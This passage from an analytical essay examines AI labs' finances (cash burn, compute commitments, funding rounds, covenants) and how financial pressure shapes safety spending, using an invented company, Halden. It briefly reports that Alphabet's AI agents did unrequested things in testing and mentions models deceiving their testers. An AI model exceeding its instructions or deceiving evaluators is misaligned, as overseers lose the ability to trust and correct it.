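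Teams also compete for staff. When Meta turned towards frontier AI, it offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, one of which could cost as much as a whole group of safety researchers within a fixed salary budget. GlobalData expects that large technology companies may have to reorganise their workforces and prioritise projects with demonstrable returns. That would put safety teams at a disadvantage, because they can rarely show which accidents they have prevented.

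None of the five companies publishes a budget for AI safety. Even their total spending on AI is uncertain because, as Murugaboopathy and Dogra point out, they don't consistently separate it from other investment. Anthropic reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week in July. If Alphabet spent the same share of its $7.7 billion on safety, that would be about $460 million a quarter, less than 1% of what it spent on buildings and equipment. The true figure could be several times higher or lower. Alphabet warned investors in its October report to regulators that its AI agents had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked them to do, but its accounts don't show how much it spends on preventing this.

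## How long can the standalone labs keep spending?

OpenAI has enough cash to last until about 2028 on its current plans without raising more. Anthropic already brings in slightly more cash than it spends. Neither has an older business like Alphabet's advertising to fund it if investors lose interest in AI. xAI, another large American lab, now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX.

### OpenAI's losses and its cash burn

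OpenAI's revenue more than tripled to $13.1 billion in 2025. Audited accounts that leaked in 2026 show an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of about $39 billion, yet the company burned only about $8 billion in cash. Research and development alone cost $19.2 billion, more than its revenue.

Much of OpenAI's operating loss came from expenses that used no cash. The company paid its staff partly in shares and paid for some of its compute with credits from Microsoft, one of its main investors, and both count as expenses. The net loss also includes a large one-off non-cash charge from OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

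OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026, but it now expects to burn $45 billion over the whole year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That leaves about $41 billion for the other three quarters, or nearly $14 billion each. OpenAI's operating loss, excluding stock compensation, was $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Cash is therefore probably leaving faster than these losses suggest. 中财网's *OpenAI预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元 远高于年初预计的250亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the cash burn to buying compute, building infrastructure and developing hardware. Accountants spread some of these costs over later years, so the cash is spent before the full cost appears in the losses.

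OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, $5 billion more than it forecast in February, but its expected burn has risen by $20 billion. The increase must come from higher spending, which is running about $25 billion above plan.

### How the forecasts grew

The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* compares forecasts OpenAI made on three dates. The last column adds the figures from December 2026. Negative numbers are cash burn.

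| Year | Forecast in early 2025 ($ billion) | Forecast in the third quarter of 2025 ($ billion) | Forecast in early 2026 ($ billion) | Forecast in December 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | Not reported |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | Not reported |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | Not reported |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn a total of $27 billion from 2026 to 2029. A year later it expected to burn $218 billion over the same four years. The forecast for 2030 hardly changed, so the company kept promising investors roughly the same reward for a much larger outlay.

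OpenAI's December figures imply higher spending in 2027 as well as 2026. Its forecast cash burn for the two years combined barely changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but it raised its 2027 revenue forecast from about $62 billion to $105 billion. Since forecast revenue for 2027 is $43 billion higher and forecast burn only $17 billion lower, planned spending for that year must have risen by about $26 billion.

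The forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling in a year. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion. Costs would probably fall somewhat, because serving fewer customers takes less compute, but OpenAI has signed long contracts for much of its compute. Investors also have some reason to doubt its revenue figures. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI told them that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was nearly $20 billion less than the company had told them a month earlier.

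### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI ended 2025 with about $40 billion in cash. That money would have run out in the spring of 2027 on the forecasts OpenAI made in early 2026. But investors committed another $122 billion in March 2026, and OpenAI held more than $100 billion by the end of September, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Investors put money in faster than OpenAI used it, so its cash more than doubled in nine months even as its burn accelerated.

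The table starts from $100 billion at the end of September 2026 and assumes OpenAI raises no new money. All but the first row assume it burns $14 billion in the last quarter of the year.

| Assumption about later burn | Cash runs out |
|---|---|
| $3.7 billion a quarter, as in early 2026 | Mid-2033 |
| $40 billion a year from 2027 | Early 2029 |
| $40 billion in 2027 and $85 billion in 2028 | Mid-2028 |
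| $75 billion in 2027, because revenue only doubles, and $85 billion in 2028 | Early 2028 |

The third row is the most natural reading of OpenAI's own forecasts, although the 2028 figure is from early 2026 and may be outdated. The first row is misleading because it relies on a single quarter at a company growing this fast.

Another $1 billion a year of safety spending would bring forward the dates in the last three rows by at most about three weeks, so OpenAI can't plausibly say that safety research would bankrupt it. Compute uses up its cash, and its plans already account for all the cash it has. OpenAI therefore has little or no available slack, in the sense used earlier, even with $100 billion in the bank.

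It is harder to say whether OpenAI has much recoverable slack. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, thought the company could break even if it wanted to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, saw more danger in having too little compute than too much. Friar's claim is harder to believe now. According to 杨, OpenAI expected earlier in 2026 that its compute contracts would cost about $750 billion through 2030, and it can't simply cancel them when it runs short of money.

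OpenAI will also need new money well before it expects to generate cash. If its older forecasts for 2028 and 2029 still hold, it will need to raise about $90 billion beyond what it had in September. In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). That forecast would bring the shortfall closer to $150 billion.

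### Anthropic's profits and its $80 billion loss

Smith reported that, at the end of 2025, Anthropic expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026, and OpenAI 57%. Anthropic instead took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI is on track to burn cash equal to almost 130% of its revenue for the year.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
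|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | About −$14 billion | +$2.6 billion |
| Cash in hand | Over $100 billion | About $131 billion |

OpenAI's cash flow here is the average its forecast implies for the last three quarters of 2026. The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales its cloud partners make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look somewhat larger, but the difference in cash flow is far too big to be explained by accounting.

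According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. It had used about $10 billion of that money since its founding, less than OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

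Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Nearly all the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose investors lend Halden, the invented AI company, $10 billion when it is worth $100 billion, and can exchange the loan for a tenth of its shares. If Halden's value rises to $300 billion, a tenth of it is worth $30 billion. Accountants then record the debt as $30 billion instead of $10 billion, which gives Halden a loss of $20 billion. Halden hasn't paid out any cash for this loss, and the debt disappears once the investors take their shares.

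The more highly investors value a company with such notes, the more it appears to lose. The cost is real for the other shareholders, who have given up $30 billion worth of shares for $10 billion, but it doesn't affect how much Halden can spend. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss that quarter to the same effect.

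Anthropic then went public. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, which would have raised $56–63 billion. CBS News reported that the company raised $81.3 billion. Dina says it raised more than $100 billion but doesn't explain the difference. Even using the CBS figure, Anthropic now has about $210 billion. That would last more than four and a half years if it burned cash as fast as OpenAI did in 2026, though its commitments to buy compute are more than four times that $210 billion.

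### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and stopped being a standalone lab in the sense used here. SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. Its shares began trading in June, in a listing that was the largest in history until Anthropic's overtook it, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

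xAI no longer has to persuade investors to fund an AI lab by itself. It can draw on what SpaceX earns from its other businesses and on what SpaceX raised from the public, and SpaceX can sell more shares whenever the market will take them. A runway for xAI alone therefore means little, since xAI will have money for as long as SpaceX has it and wants to spend it on AI.

xAI's position now resembles DeepMind's. A failed funding round can't close it, but SpaceX's managers can move its money to rockets. If rockets and AI both need large investments at the same time, SpaceX gives xAI less protection than Alphabet gives DeepMind, because Alphabet's advertising business needs comparatively little investment. Shareholders may also treat the whole group as an AI company and sell when enthusiasm for AI fades, which would leave less money for rockets too.

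### What investors want to see

A private company usually raises money in rounds, each lasting weeks or months. It agrees with investors on a valuation, a price for the whole company, and sells new shares based on that price. Investors who buy at a valuation of $1.25 trillion make a profit only if somebody later values the company more highly, usually when it goes public.

OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When too few investors came forward, it cut its target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). A financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest. The lower valuation is still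 almost 50% above the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money in March.

The investors' complaints give a fair idea of what a lab must show them. They doubted they could sell at a profit, because Anthropic had just listed at $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion people had first expected, and two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion. They also worried about how fast OpenAI was burning cash and, according to Landymore, were frustrated that they couldn't see its underlying finances clearly.

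OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter, its business with companies had doubled, and it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. None of these figures is about safety. Of the investors' reported worries, the closest to safety was a fear of tighter regulation after Democrats won the midterm elections.

OpenAI has fewer alternatives than a hyperscaler if a funding round goes badly. The major agencies have not given it a credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive. It filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing, which it first expected in 2026 but has delayed to the first half of 2027. It can easily wait that long, but the slow round suggests it could have trouble raising money in 2028, when it may need far more than $20 billion.

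### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the labs' largest investors also sell them compute. Microsoft received $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. The Decoder named Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia among the investors in the funding round that OpenAI was negotiating in early 2026. Microsoft and Amazon also had long-term contracts to supply OpenAI. At Anthropic, strategic business partners hold most of one class of shares.

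Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in Halden, which spends $8 billion of the money on the chipmaker's chips. If those chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has spent a net $5 billion. In return it has shares it values at $10 billion, and it reports $8 billion of sales. Halden appears to have raised $10 billion, but it has only $2 billion left for salaries and everything else.

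This arrangement affects safety work less than it might seem, because Halden can use the chips to test and monitor its models as well as to train them, and the chipmaker earns the same either way. The chipmaker would object more to a long pause in training, since a lab that stops training buys fewer chips the next year. It also owns shares in Halden, which gives it a second reason to want the lab to grow.

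Suppliers can keep a lab running for longer than its own cash would allow. If Halden were about to run out of money, the chipmaker might well invest more to avoid losing both its stake and a large customer. But suppliers are a poor source of emergency money in a general slump. If demand for AI falls, Halden's revenue will fall at the same time as its suppliers' sales and share prices. Several hyperscalers already spend more than they bring in, so a lab and its main investors could run short of money together.

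### Does a lab take more care before a funding round?

A lab that will soon need money has a strong reason to release products quickly. Investors value it largely on its recent growth, and a three-month delay for testing can postpone a new model's revenue until after the funding round. New models, price cuts and a push into AI agents revived OpenAI's growth in the third quarter, according to Dina. A funding round also gives managers a target, and BYU's Madsen found in a study of American airlines that those that had only just missed or met their targets had more accidents.

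But a serious accident would also hurt a lab more when it is about to sell shares. Halden, now worth $200 billion, wants to sell $20 billion of new shares, which would give the new investors about 9% of the company. If an accident halves its value the week before, it would have to give up about 17% to raise the same amount. A company that isn't selling shares could wait for the price to recover. A lab preparing to list must also describe its risks in public, which makes some problems harder to hide. Rijo found that Anthropic's amended prospectus newly warned that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI.

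OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 fits the cautious side better. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the same month it began looking for $30 billion, though a new model would have helped its growth figures. It may have feared that a model that had done badly in alignment tests would embarrass it in front of investors, or it may simply have followed its safety rules, and one decision isn't enough to tell which.

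Both arguments are probably right about different kinds of safety work. Imagine that Halden is six months from a funding round and could save $500 million by cutting either its release tests or its research into rare catastrophes. Cutting the tests creates an extra 10% chance of a public failure before the round, which would cost the company $20 billion. Cutting the research creates an extra 1% chance of a disaster over the next ten years, which would destroy the company and its $200 billion value. The expected cost is $2 billion in both cases. But only a twentieth of the added risk from cutting the research falls before the round, so over that period the cut appears to cost just $100 million.

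A manager who thought only about the funding round would keep the tests and cut the research, while one who expected to run Halden for ten years would keep both. A lab about to raise money is therefore likely to take more care to prevent failures that investors might see, and less to prevent those that would come later.

How long a lab's cash will last affects how strong this temptation is. A lab with six months of cash must accept whatever price investors offer, and may fail before the disaster that its research could have prevented. OpenAI has enough cash to last until about 2028, so it can tolerate a quarter of weak growth and delay raising money, as it did when it postponed its listing.

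## Can money buy safety when compute is scarce?

Money can usually buy an AI company more compute for safety research, but compute is expensive at short notice and sometimes unavailable. Cash is more useful for getting through a delay, because the company can keep paying its bills until a model has had more tests.

### Why AI companies buy compute years ahead

Data centres take a long time to build, and builders prefer to have a paying customer first. A customer who signs early gets a lower price and a claim on machines that rivals also want. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reported that Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company's contracts run for one to 20 years.

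In early November 2026, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, and it soon raised the figure to $900.9 billion. The total includes at least $121.3 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. With some exceptions, Anthropic owes this money even if it leaves the machines idle, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

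About a quarter of the total, $213.8 billion, is less certain because those agreements either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance, a site and permits. But only $4.3 billion of this falls due in the first year, so Anthropic can't avoid much of that year's payments if these agreements end or their conditions aren't met. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

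Some contracts are much easier to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The notice period limited Anthropic's commitment to about $4 billion at a time. It also allowed SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, to take its machines back.

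Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company without enough revenue to pay for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that he plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which the company expects to beat nine times out of ten.

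Suppose Halden, the invented AI company, will need between 100,000 and 200,000 chips next year. If it reserves 200,000 and demand is weak, it pays for up to 100,000 chips it can't use. If it reserves 100,000 and demand is strong, it has to find more while its rivals are looking too. A cautious company will therefore run short of compute when business goes better than planned, which is also when it has the most cash.

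Anthropic ran short of compute in this way in the third quarter of 2026. Demand exceeded its expectations, and it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term agreements. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this compute "costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under contract. Saving the $1.7 billion difference would have turned that quarter's $567 million operating loss into a profit.

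### What happens if revenue falls short?

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of these customers can use less or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than two months' sales at the rate it reached that summer. It has been offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

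If its revenue fell, Anthropic could first let its short-term compute agreements expire, which would remove its most expensive machines. It could then use any termination rights it has, ask suppliers for easier terms, draw on its savings or sell shares. After that it would have to cut costs it controls, mainly staff and research.

In a slump, an AI company would therefore have idle machines and little cash, the reverse of its position in a boom. Safety researchers could use those machines at almost no extra cost, since the company would be paying for them anyway. But the researchers would still need salaries, so a slump threatens their jobs more than their access to compute. The company might try to rent out the machines, though few would want them if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

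### Cash slack and compute slack

Compute slack is the processing power a company has, or could quickly get, beyond what its customers and planned research need. A company can have plenty of cash slack but no compute slack. Anthropic told investors that it competes for compute with some of the world's richest technology companies, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main cloud suppliers, might put their own AI products first.

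Even a signed contract doesn't guarantee working machines. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella interviews Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who distinguishes capacity that a lab has contracted from capacity that has power and permits and is running. If a data centre opens late, he says, the lab must limit its customers' usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere.

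When every machine is busy and there are no more to rent, a company must take compute for safety from either customers or capability research, however much cash it has. Gan modelled this choice. Taking compute from customers can cost far more than the rent on the machines. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.3 billion in sales, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. At that rate, moving $100 million of compute from customers to safety research would lose almost $700 million of sales. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because a company would turn away its least valuable customers first.

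Compute can therefore have a shadow price, just as cash can. In the earlier model of Halden's safety spending, suppose the company has all the cash it wants and spends its whole safety budget on compute. If a dollar's worth of contracted compute is worth $1 to Halden, the company uses $3.2 billion worth for safety. If it is worth $2, Halden uses only $1.8 billion worth, the same as when it was short of cash. At $5 or more, Halden uses none.

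The short-term market limits how high this price can go. If Halden can rent more machines at 50% above the contract price, extra safety compute costs it $1.50 per dollar's worth, however much its customers would pay for the same machines. At that price, Halden uses $2.4 billion worth of safety compute. Money can still buy most of the safety it could have bought a year earlier, as long as there are machines left to rent.

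Anthropic evidently could find more machines in the third quarter, since it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Its safety research, at 6% of research compute, cost at most about $0.6 billion that quarter. Doubling it with short-term compute at a 50% premium would have cost up to $0.9 billion, less than a fifth of that $5.0 billion. Scarcity made safety research more expensive, but it can't by itself explain safety's low share, because managers also had to decide how to divide the extra machines.

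### Safety researchers are scarce too

It is harder to hire experienced safety researchers than to buy chips. A chipmaker can build another factory if enough customers pay in advance, but a researcher needs years to learn how models deceive their testers or how to design an experiment that would catch the deception. An AI company can offer higher pay. Anthropic can afford to, since its revenue is more than $6.6 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). But if Halden hires ten experienced people from a rival's safety team, the industry has no more safety researchers than before.

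Training new people takes time from those who already know the work. Suppose Halden has 20 experienced safety researchers and hires 40 beginners, and supervising two beginners halves the research each experienced person can do. Research output would fall immediately, and the beginners may need a year or more to make up the difference. Money spent this year might buy a stronger team in two years, but it would do little for a model due out next month.

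AI systems may ease the shortage of experienced researchers by doing more of the research. Companies could then buy research labour in this form, but it would also use more compute, and a company already using all its compute would have to take some from other work. Someone would also have to check the results, and experienced researchers are the best people to do it.

### The price of a 90-day delay

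Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay. The model would show which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers and how much cash it would use. Sharma intends the 90 days as a stress test of whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis, not as the right length for every delay.

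Payments on Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments are far from even. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would come to about $45 billion a year, or $11 billion every 90 days, due whether or not a new model ships. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the payment schedule from the prospectus, and the averages below are calculated from it.

| Period | Committed payments | Average per 90 days |
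|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 20 years | $895.4 billion | $11.0 billion |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $17.2 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $28.6 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $7.4 billion |

The even spread understates the bill for a delay in 2027 by about a third, and for one in 2029 by more than half. It also leaves out short-term compute and any contracts that Anthropic has yet to sign. Even the averages in the table hide much of the variation in payments, which will probably keep rising for part of the period before 2030.

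Anthropic now has more cash than early reports of its listing suggested. Anthropic (2026) received about $91.6 billion from the public sale of its shares, before costs, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. CBS News's figure of $81.3 billion covered neither the private sale nor 147 million extra shares that the banks took up. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the company's cash and short-term investments before the listing at $122 billion, so it should now have about $240 billion. (Mowshowitz's count of $131 billion would make it nearly $250 billion.)

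That is enough to cover 27% of all its commitments, or 14 times its average 90-day bill over the coming year. Even before the listing, only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

Delaying a new model also loses revenue. Anthropic's sales grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, to $17.0 billion. Suppose they would grow by the same amount next quarter if the model came out on time.

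- If customers buy just as much of the older models, a 90-day delay loses nothing.
- If growth stops for the quarter, it loses $5.4 billion.
- If growth stops and existing customers also cut their spending by a tenth, it loses $7.1 billion.

The loss could continue after the model comes out. If every later model also arrives 90 days late and sales keep growing by $5.4 billion a quarter, revenue will be $5.4 billion lower in each quarter than it would have been. Over a year that comes to about $22 billion, or 9% of Anthropic's cash.

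Delaying the model costs Anthropic the revenue it loses, minus anything it saves. The compute bill isn't part of that cost, because Anthropic would owe its suppliers the same amount if the model came out on time. The bill still matters because the company has to keep paying it without that revenue.

### Why a delay may cost less than it seems

A delayed model leaves the older ones on sale, and there is some evidence that customers keep buying them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when people disliked several of its models and a rival from OpenAI impressed them. Revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but sales still rose by $5.4 billion. Having unpopular models is different from having no new one, and Anthropic might have done worse if its rivals had pulled further ahead. But the episode makes a sudden collapse in sales look unlikely.

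A shortage of compute raises the cost of safety research, but it also reduces the sales Halden would lose by delaying a better model. If all of Halden's machines are already busy serving customers, it can charge more for the better model but can't sell much more of it until new machines arrive.

The effect of a delay on compute depends on whether the company delays a release or the training. If it holds back a finished model for more tests, the training machines are free for the next project. If it pauses training, it can use the machines to serve customers or do safety research.

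A company that has been renting extra machines can even save money during a pause. Suppose Halden pauses a training run on machines it rents under contract at $300 million for 90 days. If it moves customers' work onto them, it no longer needs the same amount of short-term compute, which would have cost $450 million at a 50% premium. But a cluster set up for training may not suit customers' work, the short-term agreements may have months left, and Halden will need the training machines again when the pause ends.

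Anthropic has already accepted one such delay, putting off the first stage of training a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay clearly didn't threaten its survival, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to accept it, since the model is the company's own property.

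### When does a delay threaten a company's survival?

A delay lowers profit whenever it loses revenue that the company doesn't make up elsewhere. It threatens survival only if the company runs out of money before its revenue recovers. In symbols, a company survives if

C + F > T × (B − R),

where C is its cash, F is the new money it can raise, B is its bills each quarter, R is its revenue each quarter, and T is the number of quarters until revenue recovers. T includes the time it takes to win customers back, so it can be much longer than the delay.

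Suppose Halden has $6 billion in cash, can't raise more, and must pay $5 billion a quarter. If its older models still bring in $4 billion a quarter, it uses $1 billion of its cash each quarter and can last six quarters, so a 90-day delay is expensive but survivable. But if the delay drives away half its customers, Halden uses $3 billion a quarter and has only two quarters to win them back. If that takes three, the company runs out of cash and fails.

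Anthropic is far from that position. The table starts from $240 billion in cash and the payment schedule above. It assumes that the company raises no more money, signs no new contracts and spends $22 billion a year on everything except compute, which is roughly its third-quarter rate excluding non-cash donation charges.

| Revenue from October 2026 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|
| None | Autumn 2028 |
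| Half the third-quarter level | Mid-2029 |
| The third-quarter level, without growth | Late 2030 |
| Twice the third-quarter level from October 2027 | After 2030 |

Anthropic could pay its bills for about two years even with no revenue, so a single 90-day delay could not bankrupt it. The greater danger is that growth stops for several years while compute bills rise. A delay would contribute to this only if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. Without growth, a delay costing $5.4 billion would bring forward the date in the third row by about a month.

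These dates are probably somewhat optimistic, because a growing company will sign more contracts. Williams estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to earn back what it has already promised to spend. Missing that target would hurt shareholders but would not necessarily bankrupt the company. MarketWatch reported Rolfes's estimate that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up.

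OpenAI has less financial slack. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes. Its plan for 2027 assumes revenue of $105 billion and cash burn of $40 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion all year and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $95 billion, and its cash would last only until about the end of 2027, even with the $11 billion it had secured from investors by early December. It could still pay for a 90-day delay. But if the delay deterred the investors it needs for 2028, OpenAI would have to cut its spending within months.

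## Do shareholders and lenders push safety spending down?

In other industries, shareholders and lenders often push safety spending down, mostly when a company is about to miss a profit forecast or has broken the terms of a loan. At several of the largest AI companies, founders or a separate body control the board, so ordinary shareholders can't replace the managers. But these companies' share prices still depend on expectations of very fast growth, and a high share price makes it more expensive to delay a model.

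### Profit forecasts and injuries

Analysts forecast the quarterly profits of listed companies, and a company's shares often fall if it misses the forecast. Managers who expect to miss it narrowly can look for a small expense to cut. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) cites a 2005 survey in which a large proportion of managers admitted cutting maintenance and staff training to reach profit targets.

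Caskey and Ozel (2017) found more injuries at companies that had met analysts' forecasts exactly or only just beaten them, according to *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018). A company that beats a forecast by a cent is more likely to have raised its earnings deliberately to do so than one that beats it by a dollar. Busy quarters, which can raise both profits and injuries, don't easily explain the pattern because they would carry many companies well past the forecast.

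The 2018 tax study also examines changes in American states' corporate tax rates, which happen at different times. A company pays each state's tax on the business it does there. The study covers 13 tax increases and 20 tax cuts between 2002 and 2011. In the year after an increase, which averaged only 0.8 percentage points, injuries rose by 6% compared with workplaces in states that had left their taxes alone, and by 9.4% compared with workplaces just across the state border, where economic conditions were much the same. The rise was larger at companies that had barely met their profit forecasts and in industries with weak unions.

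Tax cuts had no similar effect, although they were slightly larger on average than the increases. This counts against the affordability argument, because it suggests that losing money harms safety more than gaining money helps. However, Cohn and Wardlaw found fewer injuries after the 2004 tax holiday, though injuries fell more at companies with more debt. A company that isn't short of money may pass a tax cut on to its shareholders.

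Cutting safety work could make the difference between missing and meeting a profit forecast at an AI company too. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83, which implies about 18 billion shares. One cent of profit per share is then about $180 million. Its safety compute probably cost about $360 million a quarter, and at most about $600 million. Ignoring tax, Anthropic could make up a one-cent shortfall by cutting its safety compute by 30% to 50%, and customers would not notice the cut that quarter.

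For now, investors in AI labs focus more on revenue growth than on profit. A revenue target creates a different temptation, to release a model on time and give customers the compute that safety researchers were using.

### Leaving the stock exchange

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell significantly after private equity buyouts. When a private equity firm buys a listed company, it takes the company off the stock exchange, so managers no longer have to satisfy analysts every quarter. In a 2017 draft, the researchers argued that such companies escape the pressure for quick results and can concentrate on running their operations well.

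The result is surprising because buyouts usually leave a company with much more debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw had linked debt to more injuries. Relief from short-term pressure may have reduced injuries by more than the debt raised them. Or private equity firms may buy badly run companies and put in better managers, in which case leaving the stock exchange had little effect on injuries.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, the reverse of a buyout. If pressure for quarterly results does cause injuries, Anthropic's safety work might suffer. But it already faced short-term pressure as a private company, because it had to persuade investors to buy shares in one funding round after another. A factory owned by a private equity firm may not need new investors for years. The listing replaced one kind of short-term pressure with another, and the buyout study can't show which is worse.

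### When lenders gain control

A loan agreement usually contains covenants, which are promises about the borrower's finances, such as keeping net worth above a certain level. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment, but lenders mostly use this threat to get changes they want. Chatterjee and colleagues report that about 40% of companies with debt break a covenant at some point, usually without going bankrupt. One study they cite found that companies that broke a covenant cut their workforce by 10% in the following year.

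Companies that break covenants are usually in worse shape than companies that don't, so we would learn little about lenders by simply comparing the two. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just on either side of a covenant's limit. Suppose Halden has promised its lender to keep its net worth above $10 billion. Its finances are nearly the same at $9.9 billion as at $10.1 billion, but at $9.9 billion it has broken the promise and its lender has a say in how it is run. If safety gets worse just below the limit, the lender's new power is the most likely reason.

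The study followed 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017. In the year after a company broke a covenant, it had 22% more accidents and its safety penalties rose by 83%. The increase in accidents appeared only at companies with no credit rating or heavy debt, and it was smaller where unions were strong. Both figures come from government enforcement records, and enforcement can start with a worker's complaint as well as an injury. Workers may complain more when their colleagues are losing their jobs, so the true rise in accidents could be smaller than 22%.

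On this evidence, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have little to fear from lenders. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so it would be in the vulnerable group if it borrowed heavily and then broke a covenant. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, bring forward debt repayments and endanger its access to compute (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic has about $240 billion in cash, so it is far from defaulting. Lenders generally don't intervene in a healthy company, so they would put pressure on a lab during a slump, when it would also be losing revenue.

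### How a boom makes delay expensive

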